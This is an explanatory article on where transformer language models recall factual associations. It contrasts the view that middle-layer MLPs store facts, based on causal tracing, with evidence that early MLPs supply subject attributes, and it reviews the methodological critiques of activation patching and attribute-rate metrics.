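# Early MLP layers as the source of subject attributes in language models, compared with the view that middle layers store facts

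## How a transformer processes a named entity

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a well-trained model continues with "Apple", although the prompt doesn't mention that company. The association has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, have spent several years investigating where in the network such associations are located and when the model uses them.

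Much of that work starts from two papers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced factual recall to layers in the middle of the network. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier layers are the primary source of what the model retrieves about an entity. Both papers studied MLP layers in the same two models. Following the name "Beats Music" through the network step by step helps show how their findings differ.

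### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models here). Common words usually take one token and rarer names take several. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we treat the running prompt as five tokens, one per word. The fact behind the prompt has three parts: a subject (Beats Music), a relation (owned by) and an attribute (Apple). Some papers call the attribute the object.

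Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL), which passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward layer) updates the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to it:

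x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP sublayers at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this description. Later layers can read what earlier layers have added. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that models place some features in small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them.

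Applying the equation to every layer in turn gives

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where L is the number of layers and x(0) is the token's initial vector, its embedding. In a 48-layer model, the final vector at any position is therefore the embedding plus 96 additions. This makes it meaningful to ask which addition brought in "Apple", and the candidates are the embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. There is a catch, though. Each sublayer computes its output from the total so far, so deleting m(3) also changes nearly everything that the model computes afterwards.

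### Why the last token of the name matters

An attention sublayer contains several heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over positions, then uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. GPT-style models apply a mask that gives every later position a weight of zero, so information only flows forward through the text. The MLP processes each position's vector separately, so information can move from one token to another only through attention.

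At "Beats", the model has no access to "Music", so the word could be a verb. At "Music", the last subject token, attention can bring in information from "Beats". This is the first position where the whole name is available, and the vector there is the subject representation.

The mask also stops "is owned by" from affecting the position of "Music", because those words come later. So whatever the model computes at "Music" has to serve for any question that might follow, whether about the owner, the founders or the launch date. (This does not hold when the relation comes first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is".) The model must produce "Apple" at "by", the final position, so attention also has to carry information there from the name.

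Geva and colleagues tested in GPT-2 XL whether the final position gets its information from the last subject token. They blocked attention from the final position to every subject token except one. The probability of the model's answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the prediction was usually preserved when that token was the one left open.

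The last subject token is the usual place to look, but there are exceptions. Meng and colleagues show that when GPT-2 XL recalls who makes "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and that "Electric" contributes little to locating the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". In both names, the first word nearly reveals the answer. Averages taken at the last subject token will therefore miss some names.

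### The MLP as a key-value memory

The MLP sublayer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out bias terms and the rescaling of inputs, as most papers do, its output is

m = W₂ f(W₁z)

where z is the incoming vector. The first matrix, W₁, turns z into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The function f then acts on each number separately. In the simplest case it sets negative numbers to zero; GPT-2 uses a smoother variant. The second matrix, W₂, brings the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of them per layer.

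Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked with the same calculation in a different form:

m = f(z·k₁)v₁ + f(z·k₂)v₂ + …

Here kᵢ is the i-th row of W₁, called a key, and vᵢ is the i-th column of W₂, called a value. The product z·kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. If the match is good, the neuron adds its value vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the Transformer's creators had already pointed out that the MLP could be read this way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same formula, with the biases put back in.

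A toy MLP with two neurons shows how this could work for a name. Suppose the stream has only four numbers, which represent "the previous token was Beats", "this token is Music", "related to Apple" and "related to songs". Neuron 1 has key (1, 1, 0, 0), a bias of −1 and value (0, 0, 2, 0). Neuron 2 has key (0, 1, 0, 0), no bias and value (0, 0, 0, 0.5). The function f sets negative numbers to zero.

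| At the token "Music" in | "Beats Music" | "Sheet Music" |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming vector z | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Neuron 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP output m | (0, 0, 2, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) |

Neuron 2 responds to any mention of music, while neuron 1 responds only to the full name. Neuron 1 can do this only because attention has already copied a trace of "Beats" to this position. If that trace were stronger, say 1.5, neuron 1 would reach 1.5 and add (0, 0, 3, 0), which scales the value vector without changing its direction.

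Real neurons are much less tidy, since a real model does not give each concept its own number, but there are rough counterparts. Geva and colleagues (2023) list a neuron in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL that contributes strongly at the end of "Beats Music" and whose value vector favours the tokens "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". They picked such examples by hand and left measuring how common they are to future work.

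The systematic evidence for the key-value reading comes from a smaller, 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys, found the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as fragments ending in the same word, while layers 10 to 16 had more patterns based on topic. Shallow detectors in the early layers could still be enough to recognise an entity's name, since a name is a short string of words.

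A layer's output usually blends the contributions of many neurons, so it would be wrong to assign each fact its own neuron. In that model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least roughly 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single value vector.

### Reading a vector as words

The phrase "favours the tokens" relies on a technique called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. At the end of the network, the model turns its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

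p = softmax(Ex)

The matrix E holds one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with x. Vocabulary projection scores tokens the same way, but replaces x with a vector from an earlier layer or with a single value vector.

The toy model's vocabulary is "Apple", "song" and "Music", with the vectors (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Before the MLP acts on "Beats Music", the scores are 0, 0 and 1, so "Music" leads with a probability of 58%. Afterwards they are 2, 0.5 and 1, and "Apple" leads with 63%. In a real model, the top tokens look like a list of associations. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, those for the subject representation of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". They don't look like predictions of the next word, which after a name is more likely to be something like "is".

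In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for shared concepts among the top tokens of value vectors from a small GPT-2 model. Annotators matched about 37% of the tokens to a concept, against 16% for random vectors. The difference is real, but the result for random vectors shows how easily people find themes in word lists, which is a reason for caution in trusting such lists.

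The technique also assumes that all layers represent information in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the technique fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may change form between layers. The approximation is least accurate in early layers. If "Apple" does not show up in a projection from layer 3, the information may be absent or in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

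### Removing a component and restoring one

Projection shows what a vector resembles. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene in the computation. They can remove one component during a normal run and check whether the answer gets worse. Or they can corrupt the input so that the model loses the answer, then restore one component to its original state and check whether the answer returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that removal tests whether a component is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient.

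The two tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose two MLP sublayers each add enough information about Apple for the model to answer correctly. Removing one changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant, but restoring one brings back the answer. If the model instead needs both sublayers, removing either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares these cases to the OR and AND gates of a logic circuit.

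Meng and colleagues mainly restored components, using a method called causal tracing, whereas Geva and colleagues removed them, using one called sublayer knockout. The way components are removed can also affect the results. Sublayer knockout sets outputs to zero, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpretability work, cautions that this puts the model in a state outside its normal range. Some of the resulting damage may come from that unusual state rather than from the missing information.

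### The dataset and the two models

Both groups took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing facts in models. It contains 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects. The records are derived from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts, with entities from the Wikidata database. Each record contains a true fact, a false alternative, rephrased prompts, and prompts about similar subjects. For example, a record about the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris might include a prompt about the Louvre.

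Both groups studied recall using only prompts that the model completes correctly. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, on which GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 27%. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The findings therefore describe successful recall of simple facts and may not apply when a model gets a fact wrong.

GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019) has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J (EleutherAI, 2021) has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP's input includes the output of the same layer's attention sublayer, so z = x(l−1) + a(l). In GPT-J, the two sublayers run in parallel, so the MLP's input is only z = x(l−1). At the token "Music", GPT-J's first MLP therefore has no access to "Beats", and the second layer's MLP is the earliest that could respond to the full name. In GPT-2 XL, the first layer's MLP could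 already do so.

Layer 20 is 42% of the way through GPT-2 XL and 71% of the way through GPT-J, so relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers) is better than layer number for comparing the two models. Even within one model, Meng and colleagues' number for a layer is one lower than Geva and colleagues', because the former count from 0 and the latter from 1.

### The two views

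According to Meng and colleagues, MLP sublayers in the middle layers store facts, and at the subject's last token each one takes in a vector encoding the subject and outputs properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

According to Geva et al. (2023), a broad set of attributes builds up at the last subject token, mainly from the early MLP sublayers. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the requested attribute, often using subject-attribute mappings in their own parameters.

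## The case for middle-layer MLPs as the store of facts

Meng and colleagues damaged the input to a model so that it lost a fact, then found that restoring a single internal vector at the subject's last token brought back much of the answer. MLP outputs in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery at that token. When they blocked the MLPs, restoring clean information in the lowest layers no longer helped. Together with earlier work showing that an MLP can act as a key-value memory, these results led them to infer that the middle-layer MLPs store facts about the subject.

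The experiments measure what happens while the model runs, but the conclusion is about its weights. It therefore depends on reliable measurements and a good reason to infer something about the weights from them.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save the vector at every token after every layer.
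2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle" before the first layer. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The model can still read "is in downtown", but it has lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt refers to, so it will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the researchers replace the vector at one token and one layer with its clean version. The model then computes everything that follows as usual, from this one clean vector and the remaining noisy ones.

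Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an invented example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run. The total effect is 55 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30, so restoring one clean vector recovers more than half of the probability lost to the noise. The term "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Here the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the answer, and the restored vector is one point the influence may pass through.

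Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where clean information helps. Averaging the results over many prompts gives the average indirect effect of each location.

### Results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced their 1,000 prompts using ten noise samples for each. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 points.

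Restoring vectors helped at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from the vector there. It also helped at the last subject token in the middle layers, which the researchers describe as a new discovery. The average indirect effect at that token peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. Their numbering starts at zero, so layer 15 is the sixteenth layer, a third of the way through the model.

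The paper's appendix and main text disagree about this peak. According to the appendix, restoring the vector at around layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0%, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the best group of MLP layers, which matches the main text, so the figure for the single vector may be an error.

Restoring a whole vector doesn't show whether the MLP or attention sublayers were responsible for the effect. To separate them, the researchers restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring the output of a single sublayer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs from ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below the layer in question to five above it.

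| Restored component | Token | Layers restored at once | Peak average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 1 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 10 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs | Last subject token | 10 | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 10 | about 8 points |

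MLP outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs at the subject, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The MLP window with the largest effect runs from layer 13 to layer 22, about a fifth of the network, so the experiment identifies a broad region rather than a particular layer.

Results also varied a lot between statements. When the researchers picked the most effective MLP window for each statement, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean value. Part of that improvement comes from choosing the best of many windows after seeing the results. Some statements didn't fit the pattern. "Madame" was the decisive token in the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died. In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no group of MLPs at the tokens of the musician's name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

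GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (44 layers, 20 billion parameters) produced similar maps, with a large role for MLPs at the last subject token. However, attention in the first few layers at that token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention parameters may store more of the facts in these models, or that the models may have to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers. The traces alone don't show which explanation is right.

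### The severing test

Suppose that restoring the clean vector for "Needle" at layer 5 makes the model predict "Seattle" again. The vector might already contain the city, or it might only identify the Space Needle, with later MLPs supplying the city. Ordinary tracing gives the same result in both cases because the later MLPs can still respond to the clean vector.

Meng and colleagues separated the two possibilities by cutting the later MLPs out of the process:

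1. They ran the corrupted prompt and saved the output of every MLP at the token being tested.
2. They ran it again and restored the clean vector at one layer, as before.
3. In the layers above, they forced the MLPs at that token to produce their saved, corrupted outputs, whatever input they received. Attention continued to work normally.
4. They compared the indirect effect with the one from ordinary tracing.

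With the MLPs frozen, clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. A vector from a low layer therefore helps only if later MLPs can process it. A vector from a higher layer already contains what the rest of the model needs. This shift happens across the middle layers, which suggests that the MLPs there make an essential change to the vector. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

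The severing test is good evidence that MLPs are needed, but a null result from it can't rule out attention. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the restoration and severing tests on 17 models. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, yet severing the attention layers where this effect was most concentrated reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers. The researchers explain that information can travel through other attention routes when one is blocked, whereas an MLP works on one token and has no alternative route. When they instead set the outputs of early attention sublayers to zero, the loss was substantial.

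### The localized factual association hypothesis

The hypothesis that Meng and colleagues drew from these results places factual associations along three dimensions:

- the component: MLP sublayers, as opposed to attention;
- the depth: a range of middle layers;
- the position: the point at which the model processes the subject's last token.

Tracing most directly supports the claim about token position, since the middle-layer effect is concentrated at that position. The comparison of MLP and attention outputs supports the claim that MLPs are responsible, and the severing test supports both the role of MLPs and the importance of the middle layers. The strong effect of attention at the last token fits the rest of the proposed mechanism, in which attention copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt.

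"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. It bases this on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. That study examined BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so it is uncertain whether the finding applies to GPT-style models.

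The conjecture concerns where a fact could be stored, and doesn't imply that each fact is confined to one layer. In the tracing experiments, restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, which the researchers took to mean that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. If the conjecture is right, rewriting one middle layer should still be enough to insert a new fact, and they developed an editing method, ROME, to test this.

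Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers the subject's vectors must pass through before Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the clean embedding of the name and fed it straight into a higher layer. The skipped layers received vectors from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers. They repeated this step until the search found no more layers to skip, leaving a set of layers that the vectors still passed through.

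Across 2,000 prompts per model, these sets averaged 5.9 members in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one, and they often had gaps. When the researchers let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different set that also worked in 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen.

This supports the conjecture in that different layers can do equivalent work. However, recall usually takes several of them acting in sequence, which undermines it. Hochman and colleagues caution that the deeper alternatives may play no part in a normal run. Because they kept or skipped whole layers, their results don't separate the role of MLPs from that of attention.

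In their experiment, the vectors at the name were on average sufficient after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Both are earlier, relative to the model's depth, than the peak in GPT-2 XL. However, most of the prompts stated the relation before the name, so the model could already use the relation when it processed the name.

### Do the results depend on the method?

The most detailed criticism of tracing is Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They found that the results changed with how they corrupted the prompt, how many layers they restored at once, and how they scored the answer. Earlier researchers had often made these choices without much discussion.

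They first replaced the noise with a different name, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", for example, so that the corrupted prompt was still an ordinary sentence. They used 145 pairs of prompts matched for length and restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The clear peak that appeared with noise around layer 16 at the last subject token was hardly noticeable with replaced names. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced names.

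Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, which disrupts its computation as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the correct name, and on normal prompts they place 58% of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, these heads kept working and attended to the name that was now correct. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

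Meng and colleagues anticipated part of this concern in 2022. They tried uniform noise and noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Both produced usable traces, although the effects were smaller. Noise at one standard deviation instead of three was too weak because the model mostly kept its answer, leaving little to restore. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the peak stayed at the last subject token. It should have moved if it merely marked the last noisy token.

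These checks are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular kind of noise. But they all use noise, so they don't resolve the criticism based on replacing names.

A lower peak with replaced names doesn't prove that the noise results are wrong, because the two methods remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps whatever the two have in common, such as being a famous landmark in a European capital, and gives the model a competing answer that the restored layers have to outweigh. Zhang and Nanda explicitly decline to call the noise results illusory. In arithmetic problems with GPT-J, they found the reverse pattern, with replacement giving peaks up to four times as sharp as with noise for some operations. They advise using replacement where possible.

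The number of layers matters too. If each MLP contributed independently, restoring five layers together should have about the same effect as restoring each one separately and adding up the results. In GPT-2 XL, with noise, the joint effect was larger:

| Layers restored together | Joint peak relative to the sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

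Restoring layers one at a time produced a weak peak or none. Restoring a block of layers may produce a higher peak because it keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, or because the layers jointly perform a computation that none of them can complete alone. The second explanation would fit the idea that information accumulates across the middle layers, so the extra height isn't necessarily an artefact. But the height reflects the effect of the whole block and doesn't show how important the layer in the centre is.

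The choice of metric affects how much the last subject token stands out. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. The alternative is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. Because of softmax, equal gains in logit difference don't produce equal gains in probability. With only two candidates, moving the difference from −4 to −2 raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 12%, while moving it from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. Measuring probability can therefore make strong sites look stronger and hide weak ones.

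Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the name. With noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference. With replaced names, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. So the middle tokens had the larger effect in one of the four combinations, noise with logit difference.

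Clean MLP outputs at the subject still help to recover the answer, but the sharp peak in the original maps depends a good deal on the use of noise, wide windows and probability. The evidence therefore supports the involvement of MLPs at the subject better than it supports claims that rely on the peak's exact height or location.

### Tracing in newer models

Later models differ from GPT-2 XL in size, training and architecture. Choe and colleagues traced 100 correctly recalled statements in each model they studied, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Models from the GPT and LLaMA families mostly showed the same strong MLP effects at the last subject token, in layers the researchers call early. In the Qwen family, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention sublayers were also important. The researchers conclude that these models store a substantial part of their factual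 associations in attention.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Without early attention, information from the earlier words of the name can't reach the last subject token. The model may then be unable to tell which entity the prompt is about, in which case it will fail to recall the facts wherever they are stored. We would therefore expect early attention to have a strong effect under either account.

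Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the MLP site in both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen. They restored several layers at once because restoring a single layer had little effect here too.

They also traced two masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The strongest MLP effects still appeared at the last subject token, in the early-to-middle layers. That token's importance is usually explained by its being the first position with access to the full name, but in these models every token can attend to the whole text. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it provides better evidence that the pattern doesn't require left-to-right training.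 The peaks in both models were lower and more spread out than in the matching left-to-right models.

In mixture-of-experts models, each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) reports that the site selected for study in one such model, Mixtral, was part of a broad band of middle layers and wasn't sharply distinct from its neighbours. The experiments on individual experts were done at the final position of the prompt, so they provide little evidence about processing at the subject.

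### From mediating an answer to storing a fact

Even a perfect tracing experiment would not be enough to show that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Tracing restores activations, the temporary values that a model computes for one prompt, while stored facts would have to be in the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. A middle-layer MLP could be essential to an answer because its weights contain the fact, or because it processes a fact that came from somewhere else.

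Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem. In Model A, the early MLPs turn the name into a code that means "Space Needle", and a middle MLP converts that code into "Seattle". In Model B, an early MLP already produces "Seattle", but in a form that the attention heads in the upper layers can't use. A middle MLP translates it into a usable form, as it would for any other city.

| Intervention at "Needle" | Model A | Model B |
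|---|---|---|
| Restore the vector after the early MLPs | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Restore the same vector and freeze the later MLPs | No recovery | No recovery |
| Restore the vector after the middle MLP and freeze the later MLPs | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Restore only the middle MLP's output | Answer returns | Answer returns |

Model A stores the association between the Space Needle and Seattle in its middle layer's weights, while Model B stores it in its early layer's weights. Causal tracing can't distinguish the two models because they behave identically in every test, including the severing test.

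Hochman and colleagues list three jobs that a necessary layer might do: extract all or part of the attribute from the model's parameters, prepare the subject's representation for that extraction, or convert the extracted value into a form that the model can decode. Only the first involves storing the fact. Their own conclusion that knowledge is spread across the parameters of many layers has the same problem, because they too intervened on activations. The mixture-of-experts study, more cautiously, states that the effects it measured do not identify where knowledge is stored.

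Besides tracing, Meng and colleagues investigated storage in the weights as a separate question. They used ROME to change the weights of one middle layer and checked whether the model's outputs reflected a new fact. This tests more directly what those weights can hold, although being able to write a fact into a layer doesn't prove that the original was stored there.

A more direct way to distinguish the two models is to examine the vector at "Needle" before the middle layers act on it. In Model A, the vector would identify the landmark but not yet contain the city, while in Model B it would already contain information about Seattle.

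## The case for early MLPs as the source of subject attributes

Geva and colleagues directly examined the vector at the end of the subject's name. They projected it onto the vocabulary to get a ranked list of tokens, then counted how many of the top 50 were related to the subject. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly half were. Deleting the outputs of early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that the early MLPs are the main source of what the model retrieves about an entity.

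How strongly these results support that conclusion depends on what the count measures and how much we can learn from a deletion about where information came from.

### Measuring the attributes in a vector

The study began with an informal observation about the top tokens. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens for the American football player Joe Montana include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". For Chromecast, Google's streaming device, they include "HDMI", "USB" and "Google".

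To measure this across many subjects, Geva and colleagues needed a way to decide which tokens belong to which subject. They didn't ask people to judge, because human ratings of how closely two words are related tend to disagree. Instead, they built a set of candidate attributes for each subject from Wikipedia:

1. They searched a 2021 copy of English Wikipedia for the subject's name and retrieved 100 paragraphs. The search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how well their words match the query.
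2. They kept only the paragraphs with the exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section. Otherwise, a search for "2020 Summer Olympics" could bring in paragraphs about the 2004 Games. On average, 58 paragraphs per subject remained for the GPT-2 XL sample and 54 for the GPT-J sample.
3. They split these paragraphs into tokens, then removed duplicates, tokens of fewer than three characters and common words such as "the". This left an average of 1,154 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL and 1,073 for GPT-J.

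The attributes rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that belong to this set:

attributes rate = (number of top-50 tokens in the candidate set) / 50

Suppose the model has just read "Mark Messier", the name of a Canadian ice hockey player. If 24 of the top 50 tokens occur in the Wikipedia paragraphs about him, the attributes rate is 48%.

### Chance and the wrong-subject control

GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an average candidate set of 1,154 tokens covers about 2.3% of it. Fifty tokens drawn at random would include about one candidate. A rate near 50% is more than twenty times as high as chance.

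The baseline depends on how researchers filter the tokens. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) uses a version of the metric that removes common words and short tokens from both the model's top 50 and the candidate set. If such a filter excluded a fifth of the vocabulary, the baseline would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%.

A more serious problem is that random tokens are too weak a baseline. The vocabulary contains many word fragments and rare strings that would hardly ever appear in an encyclopedia, while a model that has just read a person's name is likely to rank words that suit people in general highly. In GPT-J's layer 22, "National", "Award" and "career" are among the top tokens for both Joe Montana and Mark Messier. These words probably occur in the candidate sets of many athletes, so they would raise the attributes rate even if the model had confused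 one athlete with another.

A fairer test would also score each vector against another subject's candidate set. Suppose 24 of Messier's top 50 tokens are in his own set and 9 are in the set for the composer Leonard Bernstein. The rates are 48% and 18%, and only the 30-point difference is evidence that the vector contains something specific to Messier. Comparing him with another hockey player would be a stricter test, because both sets would contain "NHL" and "ice".

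Geva and colleagues compared the last subject token with the first token of the name, the token after the name and the final token of the same prompt. In the middle and upper layers, the rate was substantially higher at the last subject token. This shows that the effect is concentrated at the end of the name, but not that the words are specific to the entity.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared subjects in five models. It measured how strongly each MLP's output at the last subject token favoured words associated with the subject, then subtracted the result for another subject's words. One set of words came from a dataset of known relations and another from Wikipedia. It excluded the correct answer and the tokens of the subject's name, so the measure reflects other associations. The table gives the largest difference found below the final layer, with layers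 counted from 1.

| Model | Number of layers | Known attributes | Wikipedia words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0.073 at layer 46 | 0.040 at layer 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.160 at layer 22 | 0.198 at layer 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.229 at layer 24 | 0.186 at layer 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.151 at layer 31 | 0.231 at layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.395 at layer 25 | 0.329 at layer 27 |

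Every excess is positive, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. However, Kukreja and colleagues calculated the intervals after choosing the layer with the highest value, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. The effects are also small. Adding 0.073 to one token's score, with the others unchanged, would raise its odds by about 8%. The sum of many MLP outputs could favour the subject's words more strongly than any single output does.

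Nine of the ten peaks are in the top third of the network. The exception, the Wikipedia peak in GPT-2 XL, is in the first layer and is the smallest in the table. So MLPs add entity-specific words, but these are easiest to read in late layers. Late MLPs may add most of them, or early MLPs may add them in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

The study also found associations at ordinary words. When an irrelevant sentence about computers preceded the question, the MLPs at the words in that sentence favoured related vocabulary. First names such as "Mary" and "John" in short invented stories were not similarly enriched with factual attributes, which makes sense because a first name alone doesn't identify a specific person.

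### Related words and true facts

The attributes rate counts words that appear near a subject in text, whether or not they describe it correctly. At layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for Messier include hockey teams he played for (the Oilers, the Rangers and the Canucks) and teams he didn't (the Islanders and the Leafs). If the Wikipedia paragraphs mention all five, the metric counts them equally. Likewise, the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

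None of the filtering steps removes the subject's own name, so "iPod" would normally count as an attribute of "iPod Classic". Some of the score may therefore come from the model retaining the name it has just read.

Geva and colleagues present the metric as an approximation of relatedness and describe the candidate tokens as likely attributes. This approximation is enough to show that the model builds up associations, but showing that it has retrieved a particular fact would require a narrower test. One such test is whether "Oilers" ranks above the names of teams that Messier never joined.

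Sharma and colleagues tested whether the attributes rate could measure a model's knowledge of a field. They further trained copies of Llama-2-7B on papers about artificial intelligence (AI), materials science and other subjects, then compared each copy's attributes rate for AI terms with its ability to complete sentences about AI. The two were uncorrelated, as they were in GPT-2 XL.

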